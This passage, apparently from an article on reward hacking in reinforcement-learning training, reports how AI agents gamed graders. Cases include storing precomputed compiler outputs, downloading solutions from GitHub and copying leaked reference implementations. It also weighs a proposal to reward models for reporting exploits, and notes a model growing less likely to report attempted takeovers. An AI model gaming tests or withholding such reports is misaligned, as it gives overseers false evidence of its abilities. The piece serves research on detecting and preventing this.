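The stored outputs are a better example of an exploit that a simple search might miss. The task was to write a C compiler. The designers expected that an agent might memorise the results for the public test programs, so the grader also used copies with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs and stored each result under a key that ignored names and spacing. Its submission matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest submission.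 A hack agent that knew about the altered copies might have found the same trick, but a simple search that only tried an ordinary table of outputs would have suggested that the defence worked.

Repairs during the run also led agents to other exploits, as they do in a hacker–fixer loop. After Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from one set of software tasks, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the solution from GitHub instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Xiaomi dealt with such substitutions by repeating its search before training, while Zarov and colleagues found this one during the run, after agents had already earned reward from it.

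*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with leaked solutions. It trained language models on a mixture of tasks, including CodeWorld, in which the agent adds features to existing software. In one early run, agents used an exposed reference implementation in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward, so training was teaching the model to copy. The agents found the code in build folders, package archives and caches. Xiaomi's hack agent searched the same kinds of places, so a similar search before training would probably have found the leak.

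Zhang and colleagues did screen their software tasks before training, but they were measuring difficulty. A model made eight attempts at each task, and the share that earned a reward became the task's estimated success rate, p. Within the group of tasks with at least one success, the chance of choosing a task for training was proportional to

exp[−(p − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.25²)]

This favours tasks that the model can solve only occasionally. A task with one success in eight attempts gets about 80 times the weight of a task with eight successes. If the one success came from copying a leaked solution, the software would keep giving the model a task that it could pass only by cheating. The paper doesn't report whether this happened. Only 538 of the 3,122 CodeWorld tasks had at least one success in the initial attempts, so a language model could have checked every successful attempt for copying before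 training began.

### Rewarding the model for reporting flaws

A team can also use the training run itself as a search. In the trial run described earlier, the model is prompted to exploit the grader and report how. A related proposal, not yet tested, is to let the model report flawed tasks during real training and give it a higher reward for an accepted report than for passing the test, perhaps 110% of the normal reward.

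To support its report, the model would explain the exploit and submit two nearly identical wrong answers, of which only the one that uses the exploit should pass. Several language-model judges would examine the evidence, and a person would confirm each accepted report and repair or withdraw the task. The team would also include some tasks it believed were secure, to catch false reports, and some with known flaws, to catch models that exploited the flaws without reporting them.

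The incentive to report an exploit is weaker when judges reject some true reports. Suppose an unreported exploit always earns 1 point, an accepted report earns 1.1 and a rejected report earns nothing. Reporting then earns more on average only if the judges accept more than 1/1.1, or 91%, of true reports. If monitoring catches half of all unreported exploits and cancels their reward, the threshold falls to 45%. The proposal therefore depends on monitoring that already catches a substantial share of exploits.

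A larger bonus would also lower the threshold, but looking for flaws would then bring more reward than learning the task. It would also encourage false reports, since a model that can't solve a task has little to lose by claiming that the task is broken. The proposal would penalise models that often make such claims. After an occasional mistake, the model would get the same task again without the option to report it.

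A more serious difficulty is that the required evidence, a wrong answer that passes, can't demonstrate one of the most common exploits. When an agent copies a leaked solution, as in Xiaomi's early experiments and in CodeWorld, its answer is correct. The model would instead have to show where it found the solution, and the judges would need a separate way to confirm that it should not have had access.

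Like the trial run, the method would miss exploits that the model doesn't recognise, and rewarding reports could make the model better at finding flaws in other systems. But not rewarding reports may also be risky. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in three invented situations where it could report other agents' wrongdoing to people. It almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but during training it became less likely to report an attempted takeover or cyberattack. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they have not tested that explanation. They plan to try rewarding reports in later work.
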